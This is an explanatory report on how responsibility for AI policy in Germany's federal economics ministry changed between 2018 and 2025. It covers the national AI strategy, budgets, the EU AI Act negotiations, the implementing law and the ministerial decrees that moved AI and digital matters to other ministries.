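# Germany's Federal Economics Ministry and artificial intelligence, 2018–2025: from BMWi to BMWK to BMWE

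## The ministry's three names and how its powers are assigned

Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy is responsible for economic policy, industry, small and medium-sized firms, foreign trade and energy. It has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, when it helped write the national AI strategy. It later took part in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. In May 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz moved most of the ministry's digital responsibilities to the research ministry and a new Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS).

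Between 2018 and 2025, the ministry had three abbreviations but only two full names. BMWi and BMWE both stand for *Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie* (Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy). BMWK, used in between, refers to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action.

| Abbreviation | Name | Minister | Party | In office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMWi | Economic Affairs and Energy | Peter Altmaier | CDU (Christian Democrats) | 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021 |
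| BMWK | Economic Affairs and Climate Action | Robert Habeck | Greens | 8 December 2021 to 6 May 2025 |
| BMWE | Economic Affairs and Energy | Katherina Reiche | CDU | since 6 May 2025 |

The first name predates Altmaier's term, since the Social Democrat Sigmar Gabriel was minister for economic affairs and energy in 2016. The third is still current. *Wirtschaftsetat bei 5,65 Milliarden Euro* (Hausding, 2026), a preview of the November 2026 budget debate, uses the abbreviation BMWE, and dpa-AFX's *Wirtschaftsministerin Reiche drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen* (2026) reports that Reiche was pressing for pension and labour-market reform as economics minister that month.

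### How a ministry gets its responsibilities

Germany has no general statute that lists what each ministry does. The chancellor decides this in outline under § 9 of the federal government's rules of procedure, by an organisational decree (*Organisationserlass*) of a few pages that usually appears on the day a new government takes office. Parliament does not vote on it. Merz's decree, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), is typical. It opens with a reference to § 9 and takes effect at once. It lists the new and renamed ministries first, then the transfers, ministry by ministry, including the ministry that loses each responsibility.

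A decree lists only changes, and everything else stays where it was. A ministry's portfolio (*Geschäftsbereich*, its responsibilities together with the agencies under it) therefore results from many decrees, some of them old. For example, Angela Merkel's decree of 14 March 2018 amended one from 1989, according to Omnilex's entry for the *Organisationserlaß des Bundeskanzlers* (1989).

The chancellor leaves the details to the ministers concerned. Under the 2018 decree, they had to settle them among themselves and report the result to the head of the Chancellery, according to gesetze.legal's *VI. BKOrgErl 2018* (2018). Ministers do this in administrative agreements. Only these agreements, or what the government tells parliament about them, show which units and how many people actually moved.

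Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the chancellor sets general policy guidelines. Ministers run their portfolios within those guidelines, independently and on their own responsibility, and the cabinet decides disputes between them. A chancellor can take AI policy away from a minister by decree, but has much less say over how the minister conducts it day to day.

Most matters involve several portfolios, and AI involves nearly all of them. The government therefore names a ministry with lead responsibility (*Federführung*), which drafts and coordinates while the others have a right to be heard. In a reply to members of parliament, *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), the government explained that the lead ministries for the AI strategy were responsible for its content and for involving everyone else under the ministries' joint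 rules of procedure.

Three ministries jointly led that strategy, a common arrangement in German digital policy. Lead ministries have to agree on a draft before showing it to the rest of the government, so readers can seldom tell from the finished text which ministry wanted what.

Responsibility for an agency can also be split between ministries. German administrative law distinguishes supervision of an agency's staff and organisation (*Dienstaufsicht*), of the lawfulness of its actions (*Rechtsaufsicht*) and of the substance of its decisions (*Fachaufsicht*). After 2021, no single ministry held all three kinds of supervision over the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways.

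### Who held what in 2018

When Altmaier arrived, the BMWi did most of its digital work in one department. Its *Organisationsplan* of 1 July 2016 lists a Department VI for digital and innovation policy, which reported to the same state secretary, Matthias Machnig, as the departments for industry, foreign trade and smaller firms.

That chart dates from Gabriel's time, almost two years before Altmaier took office, but Department VI still existed when Altmaier left. A government reply of March 2022, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung* (2022), places telecommunications, post and the media industry in the department's subdivision VI A, and digital policy in VI B. The department very probably had much the same structure in 2018, though individual units may have changed in between.

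Other parts of the ministry handled some work with a digital side. In 2016 the department for smaller firms was responsible for start-up finance, the foreign trade department screened foreign investments, and Brigitte Zypries, a parliamentary state secretary, coordinated the government's aerospace policy.

Of the agencies in the ministry's portfolio, the Bundesnetzagentur mattered most for digital questions. It lists among its digital activities holding a dialogue with the market about AI, working on AI norms and standards, analysing digital platforms, and administering a funding competition for GAIA-X, a European project for shared data infrastructure. GAIA-X began in 2019, so at least that task dates from after 2018.

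The BMWi was one of three ministries that jointly led the AI strategy. It also had a modest responsibility of its own for AI standards, as the ministry that leads on standardisation for the whole government. In 2018 it was supporting a project at DIN, the German standards institute, to plan a roadmap on ethics and standards for AI in autonomous machines and vehicles. The government described this work when members of the Bundestag asked what ministries were doing about AI standards.

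The other two leads on the strategy were the research ministry and the labour ministry. The research ministry was the BMBF (education and research) until May 2025 and has since been the BMFTR (research, technology and space). It started the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert forum on machine learning, in 2017, and it sent parliament the government's answers about the strategy. The labour ministry worked through an in-house think tank, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, whose task was to study AI in ordinary companies and its effects on people's work.

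Several further ministries had AI matters of their own without a share in the lead:

- **Interior:** The portfolio included ZITiS, an office that builds technical tools for the security authorities. ZITiS planned its first AI projects for 2019, among them a knowledge-management system to pre-sort large amounts of data and pick out anomalies.
- **Justice:** Copyright was the concrete issue. Since 1 March 2018 German law had allowed automated text and data mining for non-commercial purposes. The government wanted to make commercial mining easier as well, but had to wait for the EU's copyright directive. Together with the interior ministry, the justice ministry also looked after the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that began work in September 2018 on ethical standards for algorithms and AI.
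- **Transport:** The ministry's full title was transport and digital infrastructure. It was in charge of broadband and of road traffic law, and so of the rules for automated driving.

The Chancellery coordinated the ministries. A cabinet committee on digitalisation discussed the AI strategy at its first meeting, on 27 June 2018, and was to monitor how the ministries carried it out. A Digital Council of outside experts gave advice. Dorothee Bär, the state minister for digital affairs in the Chancellery, had few powers to overrule a ministry. The government had no real digital ministry, although the BMWi, the interior ministry and the transport ministry could each look like one.

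### The decree of December 2021

Olaf Scholz became chancellor on 8 December 2021 at the head of a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, and issued an organisational decree the same day. For the economics ministry the large change was climate policy, which came over from the environment ministry and gave the BMWK its name. (Merz's decree sent climate protection back in 2025.)

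In digital policy, the economics ministry mostly lost responsibilities. Scholz turned the transport ministry into a Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) and gave it the economics ministry's responsibility for telecommunications, including legal and substantive supervision of the Bundesnetzagentur in that field, but not post. The BMDV also took over national, European and international digital policy, except for start-ups. The two ministries were to share the Digital Summit, the government's annual digital conference. The BMWK took over responsibility for computer games from the transport ministry.

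These items appear in a question from the opposition CDU/CSU group, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung* (2022). There is little reason to doubt the list, even though it is an opposition party's account of a decree, because the government's reply repeats the same items and exceptions and adds the units where the items had been.

According to the reply, on 15 February 2022 the BMDV took over most of units VI A 1 to VI A 4, parts of VI B 1 and VI B 2, and the whole of VI B 4. Thirty-eight people left the BMWK, and four joined it with the games unit. The "digital policy" that moved covered only five subjects: the principles of digital policy, data protection in telecommunications, trust services such as electronic signatures, the law on telecoms fees, and cybersecurity. The BMWK kept one part of cybersecurity, its role in a national coordination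 centre for cybersecurity in industry, technology and research.

AI is not on either list. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper of March 2022, the BMWK and the justice ministry were to lead on Germany's position on the AI Act until the end of the negotiations, with all other ministries involved. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was under negotiation at the same time but went to the BMDV. Nothing in the decree's wording distinguishes the two laws, and a reader could reasonably conclude from it that the AI Act, as European digital policy, had also gone to the BMDV.

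The government did not settle several related questions until the summer of 2022. In March it still could not tell parliament who would lead on data policy or on a planned data institute. A later paper on the division of digital responsibilities (Bundesregierung, 2022) answered most of these questions.

| Matter | Lead in 2022 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategy | Research ministry, BMWK, labour ministry | Deutscher Bundestag; Bundesregierung |
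| German position on the AI Act | BMWK, justice ministry | Deutscher Bundestag |
| EU Data Act (access to and use of data) | BMWK, BMDV | Bundesregierung |
| National data strategy | BMDV, interior ministry, BMWK | Bundesregierung |
| Concept for a data institute | BMWK, interior ministry | Bundesregierung |
| Digital economy | BMWK | Bundesregierung |
| Digital Services Act | BMDV | Deutscher Bundestag |

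Habeck started with all the formal leads on AI that Altmaier had held. Standardisation is not among the powers Scholz moved, so it presumably stayed too, since these decrees normally leave unlisted powers in place. The ministry did lose the general digital brief around AI.

According to the 2022 paper, the government classed AI as a cross-cutting technology and left each ministry responsible for AI in its own field. The three co-leads developed the AI strategy further, but this did not put them in charge of all AI policy. The health ministry, for example, remained responsible for AI in health care.

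### Staff, money and influence

A decree is good evidence of who is formally responsible for a matter from a given day, but staff numbers have to come from the agreements that follow it. The figure of 38 people comes from the agreement between the BMWK and the BMDV and includes telecommunications. The transfer was therefore much smaller than the phrase "national, European and international digital policy" suggests.

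How much a ministry can spend on AI depends on the federal budget, which parliament passes every year. In March 2022 the government told parliament that posts and spending would move between ministries at no net cost to the budget, but that it could not yet estimate the cost of equipping the staff who moved.

A ministry can supervise an agency's work without controlling its resources, as happened with the Bundesnetzagentur. From 2022 the BMDV supervised the substance of the agency's telecoms work, while the BMWK kept supervision of its staff and organisation. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, this included responsibility for the agency's personnel and operating funds.

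Influence is the hardest to determine, because even an accurate list of lead ministries reveals little about which one prevailed. The BMWK and the justice ministry shared responsibility for the AI Act, and under Scholz they were run by different parties, the Greens and the Free Democrats respectively. A German position in Brussels could have come from either ministry, or from a compromise that neither much liked. Finding out which requires the negotiating records.

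## What the ministry did on AI under Altmaier and Habeck

### The strategy of 2018

On 18 July 2018 the cabinet adopted key points for a national AI strategy, which the economics, research and labour ministries had prepared together. The three ministers set out different priorities in statements on the government website de.digital. Altmaier wanted German companies to turn research findings into products and services. Hubertus Heil, the labour minister, asked for as much investment in workers' skills as in technology. Anja Karliczek, the research minister, spoke more generally about using AI to help people, but the planned research centres and professorships fell in her field.

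The government then held six expert forums and an online consultation that drew 109 comments. According to de.digital, the cabinet adopted the full strategy on 15 November 2018, again on a joint proposal from the three ministers. Altmaier sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on his own ministry's letterhead, but he named the other two ministers as co-submitters, so this does not make the BMWi first among the three. His letter appears in the Bundesrat's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2018).

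The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) set three goals: to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so protect German competitiveness, to ensure responsible use of AI for the good of society, and to embed AI in society ethically, legally and culturally. The first goal was closest to the BMWi's work, but the government gave all three equal rank. The strategy covered only "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems.

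The Greens, then in opposition, complained that the strategy had no clear priorities, target dates or indicators of success. The government replied that AI was developing too fast to predict which applications would matter, and that setting priorities would only narrow its options. That may have been the real reason, but three ministries with an equal say would also have found it hard to agree on whose projects came first.

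A strategy paper is good evidence of what the ministries agreed to attempt, but it cannot prove that a measure was carried out, let alone that it had any effect.

### The BMWi's share of the money

The government planned to spend about €3 billion on the strategy by 2025, and put €500 million into the 2019 budget for that year and later ones. *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019), the government's reply to the Greens, contains the best breakdown by ministry. For 2019 the research ministry had €61.5 million in its own budget for AI measures, the BMWi €29.9 million and the labour ministry €0.84 million. The BMWi therefore had about a third of the three lead ministries' combined AI funds.

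The budget also contained a central pot outside the three ministries, with €50 million for 2019 and authority to commit another €450 million. Together these presumably make up the €500 million in the strategy. At the start of February 2019, eleven weeks after the cabinet had adopted the strategy, its main new funding was still blocked because the ministries concerned had not agreed on an overall plan for this money. The government nevertheless told the Greens that coordination between ministries was adequate and that AI policy needed no new governance structure.

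No comparable figure exists for the BMWi's share of the full €3 billion. The government said it would divide the sum by ministry and year in later budgets, and it did not yet say how much would go to new measures rather than existing ones.

### What the BMWi did in the first year

The government published a progress report, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, in November 2019. It is more useful than the strategy for tracing the BMWi's role because it lists the abbreviation of the responsible ministry beside each measure. Several BMWi entries match commitments from the year before.

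| Measure | Commitment in November 2018 | Status in November 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI trainers for smaller firms | Contact at least 1,000 companies a year | 33 trainers at work since June |
| EXIST, grants for start-ups from universities | Twice the earlier budget in 2019 | Budget almost doubled |
| Regulatory test beds | Help companies set them up | Handbook, first network conference, prize competition |
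| Data infrastructure | Build a trustworthy infrastructure with a cloud platform | Gaia-X concept, with the research ministry |
| Data protection | Round table with authorities and business, joint guidelines | First meeting held |

Regulatory test beds (*Reallabore*) let companies try out a technology under real conditions for a limited time, often with exemptions from existing rules. The BMWi had started a strategy for them in December 2018. Neither the test beds nor EXIST was specific to AI, so little can be inferred about AI start-ups from EXIST's larger budget.

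The largest measure specific to AI was probably the innovation competition that the BMWi opened in January 2019. It drew more than 130 ideas, and the ministry chose 16 platform projects for funding from 2020, in fields such as health, manufacturing, farming and construction. The ministry also ran a network of digital hubs, where start-ups work with established companies, and from September 2019 it paid these hubs to advise on AI. It planned a new institute for safe AI systems at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for January 2020.

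Almost all of this describes activity rather than results. For example, the entry on AI trainers gives the number of trainers but not the number of companies they reached. The government also reported that the number of AI start-ups had risen by 62 percent in a year, to 214. Most of the BMWi's programmes had been running for less than a year by then, so they can hardly explain much of that growth.

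The BMWi and the research ministry moved quickly on Gaia-X, a shared project, presenting the concept at the Digital Summit in Dortmund on 29 October 2019, less than a year after the strategy. They planned to turn it into an organisation with its own legal form, but it was still far from working infrastructure. The three lead ministries had also begun work with DIN on the roadmap for AI standards, which was meant to identify where industry needed new ones.

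### The update of 2020

In June 2020 the coalition raised planned AI spending up to 2025 from €3 billion to €5 billion as part of its pandemic recovery package. The government then revised the strategy. The new version listed supercomputers, research centres, access to data and links between research and regional business as the main uses for the extra money (Bundesregierung 2020). The government was still working on an overall plan for dividing the additional €2 billion, as it had been for the central funds in early 2019.

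The BMWi's part is harder to identify here than in the progress report, because the text mostly attributes measures to "the federal government" as a whole. Several measures clearly continue BMWi programmes. EXIST was to add a focus on AI, and the AI trainers were to reach more regions. Working groups were developing the technology for Gaia-X, and the government supported trial applications in manufacturing.

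The update also reports that only about 6 percent of companies used AI, according to a survey the BMWi published in March 2020. The survey covers 2019, so the figure is better read as a baseline than as a measure of the strategy's success. In a December 2022 statement, the digital ministers of the federal states put the share at 11 percent (Digitalminister der Länder, 2022). The difference does not show that the strategy increased adoption, because the two figures may not measure the same thing and companies had their own reasons to adopt AI.

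### Who led for Germany on the AI Act

Under Habeck the ministry's most important work on AI was legislative. The BMWK shared the lead on the AI Act with the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann, a Free Democrat, according to a BMWK release from February 2024, when the member states' ambassadors approved the act (BMWK, 2024). In September 2024 the government confirmed that the two ministries were still jointly responsible for the act and now also for implementing it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland*, 2024).

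Press reports sometimes misidentified the ministry that drafted Germany's position with the BMWK. A Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) names the digital ministry (BMDV), led by Volker Wissing, another Free Democrat. The mistake is understandable because the act went to the council of telecoms ministers in Brussels, where the BMDV presented the position that the whole German government had agreed.

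The states' digital ministers were unhappy with the result and, in December 2022, urged the federal government to negotiate with more commitment and a clearer focus on innovation. Their statement shows that they found the government too passive, but not that the division of responsibilities was the reason.

Reinhard Brandl, a member of parliament for the opposition CDU/CSU, did blame the division. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) records the digital committee's meeting on 13 December 2023, a few days after EU negotiators had agreed on the act. After the committee had questioned the BMWK and the justice ministry, Brandl told Wissing, the digital minister, that he had played no part in that discussion and that his views on the act did not seem to have entered the negotiations at all.

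Wissing disagreed. He had represented Germany on AI in the G7, where he had proposed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and he had spoken for the government in the telecoms council the week before. He said the ministries always found a common position very quickly, without friction or delay. (His account of the coordination did not hold up for long.)

Wissing also described his own programme, Mission KI, which was to connect data from different industries, draw up a funding scheme for AI innovation and develop test standards for a voluntary AI quality seal. These plans overlapped with the economics ministry's existing work on Gaia-X, business funding and standards. A company looking for help with AI could reasonably have gone to either ministry, though this does not prove that the two duplicated each other's projects.

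### The dispute over foundation models

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the risk of their use, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, have no single use, so they fit this scheme badly. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for these models. In autumn 2023, negotiators discussed a two-tier compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. TIME traced the idea to the European Commission, while Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* attributed it to Spain, which then chaired the Council.

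Germany, France and Italy rejected the compromise in a joint paper that November, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how its model works, what it can and cannot do, and the results of tests for bias and security. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards.

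There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment.

The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. If a company uses a language model to screen job applicants, the act can regulate the screening. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), supporters also argued that strict rules would hold back European developers just as they were starting to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Meta. One of these developers, the German company Aleph Alpha, had just secured funding commitments of $500 million.

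According to Euronews, the governments also objected to rules that bound only the largest providers because they thought customers might trust smaller European providers less if these were exempt. This is in tension with the argument about catching up, in which rules hurt European companies. The two arguments are compatible only if the rules are light and the same for everyone, as the paper proposed.

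Critics objected mainly to the paper's approach to enforcement. A group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that people would regard a weakened or failed act as a historic failure. The governance body could have examined the model cards, so some critics overstated their case when they said the proposal had no outside check. But the body was not required to examine them, and a developer that broke the code would have faced no penalty for an unspecified period.

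Risk can also lie in the model itself, contrary to the claim that it lies only in the application. If a model has a security flaw, every product built on it may inherit the flaw, and the companies that make those products usually cannot inspect or repair the model. Many of them are the small and medium-sized firms that the economics ministry is supposed to look after. Light rules for Aleph Alpha could have meant more work and legal risk for these firms.

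Although responsibilities were split within the German government, its position in this case was clear to other negotiators. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the BMWK, presented the paper as a proposal "we have developed", and Wissing welcomed it too. The other negotiators were not pleased. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn by the three states, and a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress on the issue.

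The three governments got only part of what they had asked for in the final deal of December 2023. The act contains special rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose a systemic risk, which is essentially the two-tier approach they had opposed. It does keep codes of practice, which fill in the rules until European standards are ready. In its release, the BMWK credits German lobbying with keeping the duties for these models limited and simple. That is plausible given the joint paper, but it is the ministry's own account, and France and Italy had pushed in the same direction.

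The ministry also said that the act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, the EU's version of the test beds, came from a German proposal. The Commission's 2021 draft already included sandboxes, so Germany can at most have shaped how they work.

### Germany's late yes

The deal still needed the member states' approval, and for several weeks Germany would not commit itself. Wissing was the main obstacle. By 26 January 2024 the German AI industry association had publicly expressed surprise at the dispute (KI Bundesverband, 2024). The association had criticisms of the act, especially of its definition of AI, but feared that failure to pass it would do more damage, because the European elections and the appointment of a new Commission could then leave companies uncertain for months.

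On 30 January Wissing gave up his opposition, and the BMWK and the justice ministry announced that Germany would vote yes, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Reuters' *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024) reported that Wissing spoke of a compromise. Any compromise had little effect on the law, since the text saw few last-minute changes, according to a source in Agence Europe's *Member States give green light to political agreement with European Parliament*. The digital industry association Bitkom (2024) was relieved that the uncertainty was ending.

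Germany's decision mattered in Brussels because France also had reservations. In *EU*, a Euractiv report on the vote, Bertuzzi (2024) wrote that Germany's support tipped the balance against France. The member states' ambassadors approved the act unanimously on 2 February.

The delay came from a minister who did not share the lead but whose agreement the government needed for a common position. There was no visible quarrel between the two lead ministries, and a single lead ministry would have faced the same problem. The arrangement did make Germany's position hard to read from outside, because the minister who spoke for the country in the telecoms council was also the one resisting the deal.

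### The draft implementing law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave member states one year to name the authorities that would enforce it. Germany needed a law to do this, and in September the government told parliament that the cabinet would consider a bill in the first quarter of 2025. The government declined to say which authority it had in mind because the ministries were still discussing the question. For the same reason, the draft budget for 2025 contained no money for enforcement.

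The two lead ministries already had a plan for supervision, which they presented to representatives of the federal and state governments that same month, according to the Bavarian government. They wanted to give the Bundesnetzagentur a central role, and the Digitalministerkonferenz, the conference of the states' digital ministers, welcomed the proposal.

The details are in a draft bill, BMWK and BMJ's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (BMJ is the justice ministry). It is undated, but the two ministries must have written it between August 2024 and the change of government in May 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur would be the default market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. It would also be the default notifying authority, which designates the bodies that test high-risk systems before sale. There were two main exceptions:

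- **Products that already had a regulator:** Authorities that supervised products under certain existing EU safety laws would also supervise the AI in them.
- **Financial services:** The financial supervisors would be responsible for AI that banks and other regulated institutions use in providing their services.

The agency would also run a coordination centre to help the other authorities interpret the act consistently, and a sandbox with priority access for smaller firms and start-ups. For especially sensitive uses, such as AI in law enforcement, the draft provided for an independent chamber of the agency's president and two vice-presidents.

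The ministries estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 129 posts by 2027, about 100 of them for the specialist work. Staff, equipment and overheads would cost about €17 million a year, plus €1.4 million for running IT systems, research and similar expenses.

The BMWK and the justice ministry, which shared the lead, had agreed on the regulator and its tasks but not on how to divide the costs. The posts were to come out of the BMWK's budget, and the two ministries were to split the other costs "in the ratio x:y".

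The bill went unfinished partly because of the shared lead, but also because the coalition collapsed in November 2024 and the government lost its majority in parliament. The law firm Noerr's *Artificial intelligence in the coalition negotiations* reported that the bill was a subject of the next coalition's negotiations in late March 2025. The negotiators had earlier agreed to create a digital ministry but seemed to be backing away from the idea, so the BMWK still had a chance to finish the law itself. Instead, the next government sent its own bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), to parliament in March 2026, seven months after the EU deadline.

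## What the decree of May 2025 took away

In spring 2025 the CDU/CSU and Social Democrat negotiators on digital policy left the planned digital ministry out of their apparently final paper, according to heise online's *Coalition negotiations*. The coalition agreement later included it. In mid-April the parties were still negotiating the ministry's tasks, size and location, dpa-AFX reported in *Digitalministerium nicht nur auf dem Klingelschild* (2025).

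Merz's decree of 6 May 2025 transferred work from the Chancellery and five ministries to the new digital ministry, the BMDS. Its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had run the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. His appointment was a surprise because he had no political experience, according to *Merz's government decree gives German digital ministry extensive powers* (Kroet, 2025).

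The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt contains these transfers out of the economics ministry:

| Matter | Receiving ministry |
| --- | --- |
| Digital policy, except post | BMDS |
| Law on the use of data | BMDS |
| Digital economy | BMDS |
| Data availability | BMDS |
| Digital sovereignty | BMDS |
| Investment screening | BMDS |
| Digital Summit | BMDS |
| Better regulation and less bureaucracy, German and European | BMDS |
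| Fundamental questions of innovation and technology policy | Research ministry |
| Fundamental questions of the development of digital technologies | Research ministry |
| High-Tech Agenda | Research ministry |
| Gigafactories | Research ministry |
| SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation | Research ministry |
| Games | Research ministry |
| Space, including the German Aerospace Center | Research ministry |
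| Climate protection and climate partnerships | Environment ministry |
| Transformation policy | Finance ministry |

The loss of climate protection explains the ministry's change of name, but neither it nor transformation policy has much to do with AI.

Several other entries are vaguer than they look. The ministry had already lost "digital policy" once, in 2021, when the phrase turned out to cover only five subjects. "Gigafactories" very probably refers to AI gigafactories, the huge computing centres that the European Commission wants to help finance, but the decree does not define the word, which can also mean battery plants.

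The words "fundamental questions" (*Grundsatzfragen*) limit what the research ministry received. The German most naturally means that the ministry became responsible for the general direction of technology policy, but not for every programme that supports a technology, so the economics ministry could keep funding technology in particular industries without contradicting the decree.

### The single mention of AI

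The decree mentions AI once, in a clause that gives the BMDS the lead on implementing the AI Act in Germany. It does not assign responsibility for AI policy in general, or for the national AI strategy that the economics, research and labour ministries had led together. The drafters added a sentence confirming that quantum technologies and nuclear fusion would stay with the research ministry, but wrote nothing similar about AI.

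Perhaps the decree does not list AI because each ministry was already responsible for it in its own field, and a shared responsibility is hard to transfer in one line. But the omission leaves unclear who leads on the AI strategy. The economics ministry could argue that it had kept its third of the lead, since the decree does not list the strategy. The BMDS could answer that the strategy is digital policy.

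The AI Act clause is odd in another way, because it appears among the transfers from the justice ministry. That ministry had only shared the lead with the BMWK, both in the negotiations and on the implementing law. Read literally, the decree moved the justice ministry's half of the lead and left the other half with the economics ministry. (Kroet reported that the BMDS would inherit "artificial intelligence matters" from the justice ministry, which is much broader than the decree's wording.)

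In practice the BMDS took over the whole lead on the AI Act. *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, July 2025) lists the act's implementation among the BMDS's main topics for the rest of that year. The BMDS then presented the implementing bill to the Bundestag. In the speech, which the Bundesregierung published, the speaker also promised that Germany would take an active part in the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the act. That fits the decree, under which each transfer includes the European and international side of a matter unless the text provides otherwise.

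The most likely explanation for the missing half is that the drafters sorted the transfers by ministry and either forgot the BMWK's share or assumed that "digital policy" covered it.

### The AI units of the digital ministry

An organisation chart shows a ministry's units and usually who heads them. It gives no staff numbers, and a unit's title is only a rough guide to its work. Charts are still a useful check on the decree, because if no unit ever appears for an item in the decree, that item may never have moved.

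The BMDS drafted an organisation chart on 18 June 2025, before it could name any heads of unit. A second draft, from 1 August, names the heads of most units that deal with AI and data. The chart of 1 May 2026 is no longer a draft (BMDS, 2026).

| Subject | June 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy | Two units: AI and data economy; AI | One unit | One unit |
| Data | One unit | Two units: data law and data economy; data protection, data use and open data | The same two units |
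| Computing infrastructure and applications | One unit | One unit | One unit |
| Start-ups | One unit | None | None |
| AI in the federal administration | One unit, also for data labs | One unit | One unit, with a Chief AI Officer |

The start-ups unit disappeared within six weeks. The decree does not mention start-ups, and Scholz had expressly left them with the economics ministry in 2021, so the BMDS had a weak claim to them from the beginning. The June draft seems to have been a plan, or perhaps an opening position in negotiations, rather than a record of what had moved.

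The units for AI policy, data, computing and the digital economy belong to a subdivision for "economy, data and AI". The unit for AI in public administration is in a different directorate, which builds shared IT for the state.

The charts also show that the decree did not clearly divide responsibilities between the BMDS and the research ministry. The research ministry is responsible for gigafactories, but the BMDS has a unit for computing infrastructure. The research ministry also handles fundamental questions of developing digital technologies, but by May 2026 the BMDS's unit for national digital policy was also responsible for promoting these technologies. The decree describes these fields so loosely that both ministries could be acting within it. A company that wants to build a computing centre for AI may still have to talk to both.

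Some of the BMDS's work on AI has no predecessor in the economics ministry. One example is its Agentic AI Hub, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in public administration. According to the Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the BMDS agreed on a budget of at most €500,000 with DigitalService GmbH, the company that runs the pilots, including €212,849 for the pilots themselves.

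The decree also gave the BMDS a veto over major IT spending in most of the federal administration, including the economics ministry. The veto covers spending of at least €500,000 a year or €3 million over a project's lifetime, and strategically important projects below those amounts. By the end of March 2026 the BMDS had reviewed more than 200 projects, attached comments or conditions to more than 50 and rejected a few. AI was one of its priorities in reviewing plans for the 2027 budget, so the BMDS now has a say in the AI systems that other ministries buy for themselves, but it has no comparable veto over their grants to companies.

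### Investment screening did not move

Investment screening is the government's review of foreign takeovers and shareholdings for risks to security or public order. The decree explicitly assigns it to the BMDS, listing it between digital sovereignty and the Digital Summit. None of the three charts shows a unit for it.

Investment screening was still in the economics ministry a year later. *Investitionsrechtliche Kontrolle von Grundstückserwerb ausländischer Investoren in Deutschland*, a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) dated 4 May 2026, describes unit V-D4 in the BMWE's foreign trade department as the German screening authority. The service had been in touch with the unit by telephone, so the description does not rest only on an outdated web page.

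Investors also continued to notify the BMWE of their transactions. They reported a record 339 in 2025, about 30 percent more than the year before, according to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The BMWE consults the foreign, defence and interior ministries in its reviews, and Dechert does not mention the BMDS among them.

A reader who relied on the decree alone would name the wrong ministry for investment screening. The drafters may have meant only takeovers in the digital sector, which would explain the item's place in the list, or the ministers may have agreed afterwards to leave the work with the people who knew it. The government's two answers to parliament about the BMDS do not mention investment screening.

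The Digital Summit, the next item in the same line of the decree, did move. Menhard (2026) reported in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that Wildberger led the summit in November 2026 and that it was almost entirely about AI.

### How many posts moved

The ministers had until 1 August 2025 to report to the head of the Chancellery on the details of the transfer. On 24 July, the BMDS was still negotiating with the ministries that had to give up staff. The government could not tell parliament how many posts or which units would move, or when.

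The decree had already fixed how many support staff, who handle personnel, budgets and office services, would move with the specialists. The quota was 10 percent of the number of specialists for transfers to the BMDS and at most 5 percent for all other transfers. If the economics ministry gave up 60 specialists, six support posts would go with them to the BMDS, but at most three to the research ministry. The difference makes sense, since the research ministry already had a central administration and the BMDS had to build one.

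The posts moved with funding for staff and materials. The decree based the transfer on each unit's size on 1 January 2025, so the economics ministry would have gained nothing by shrinking a unit that spring once it knew it would lose the unit.

By May 2026 the ministries had concluded their administrative agreements, and the transfer was complete apart from some posts in the interior ministry. The government's answer of that month has the figures:

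| Giving ministry | Posts moved to the BMDS | Support posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interior | 289.5 | 24.9 |
| Transport | 128.6 | 5 |
| Economics | 48 | 5 |
| Finance | 41 | 2 |
| Justice | 29 | 2 |
| Chancellery | 9.6 | 1.6 |

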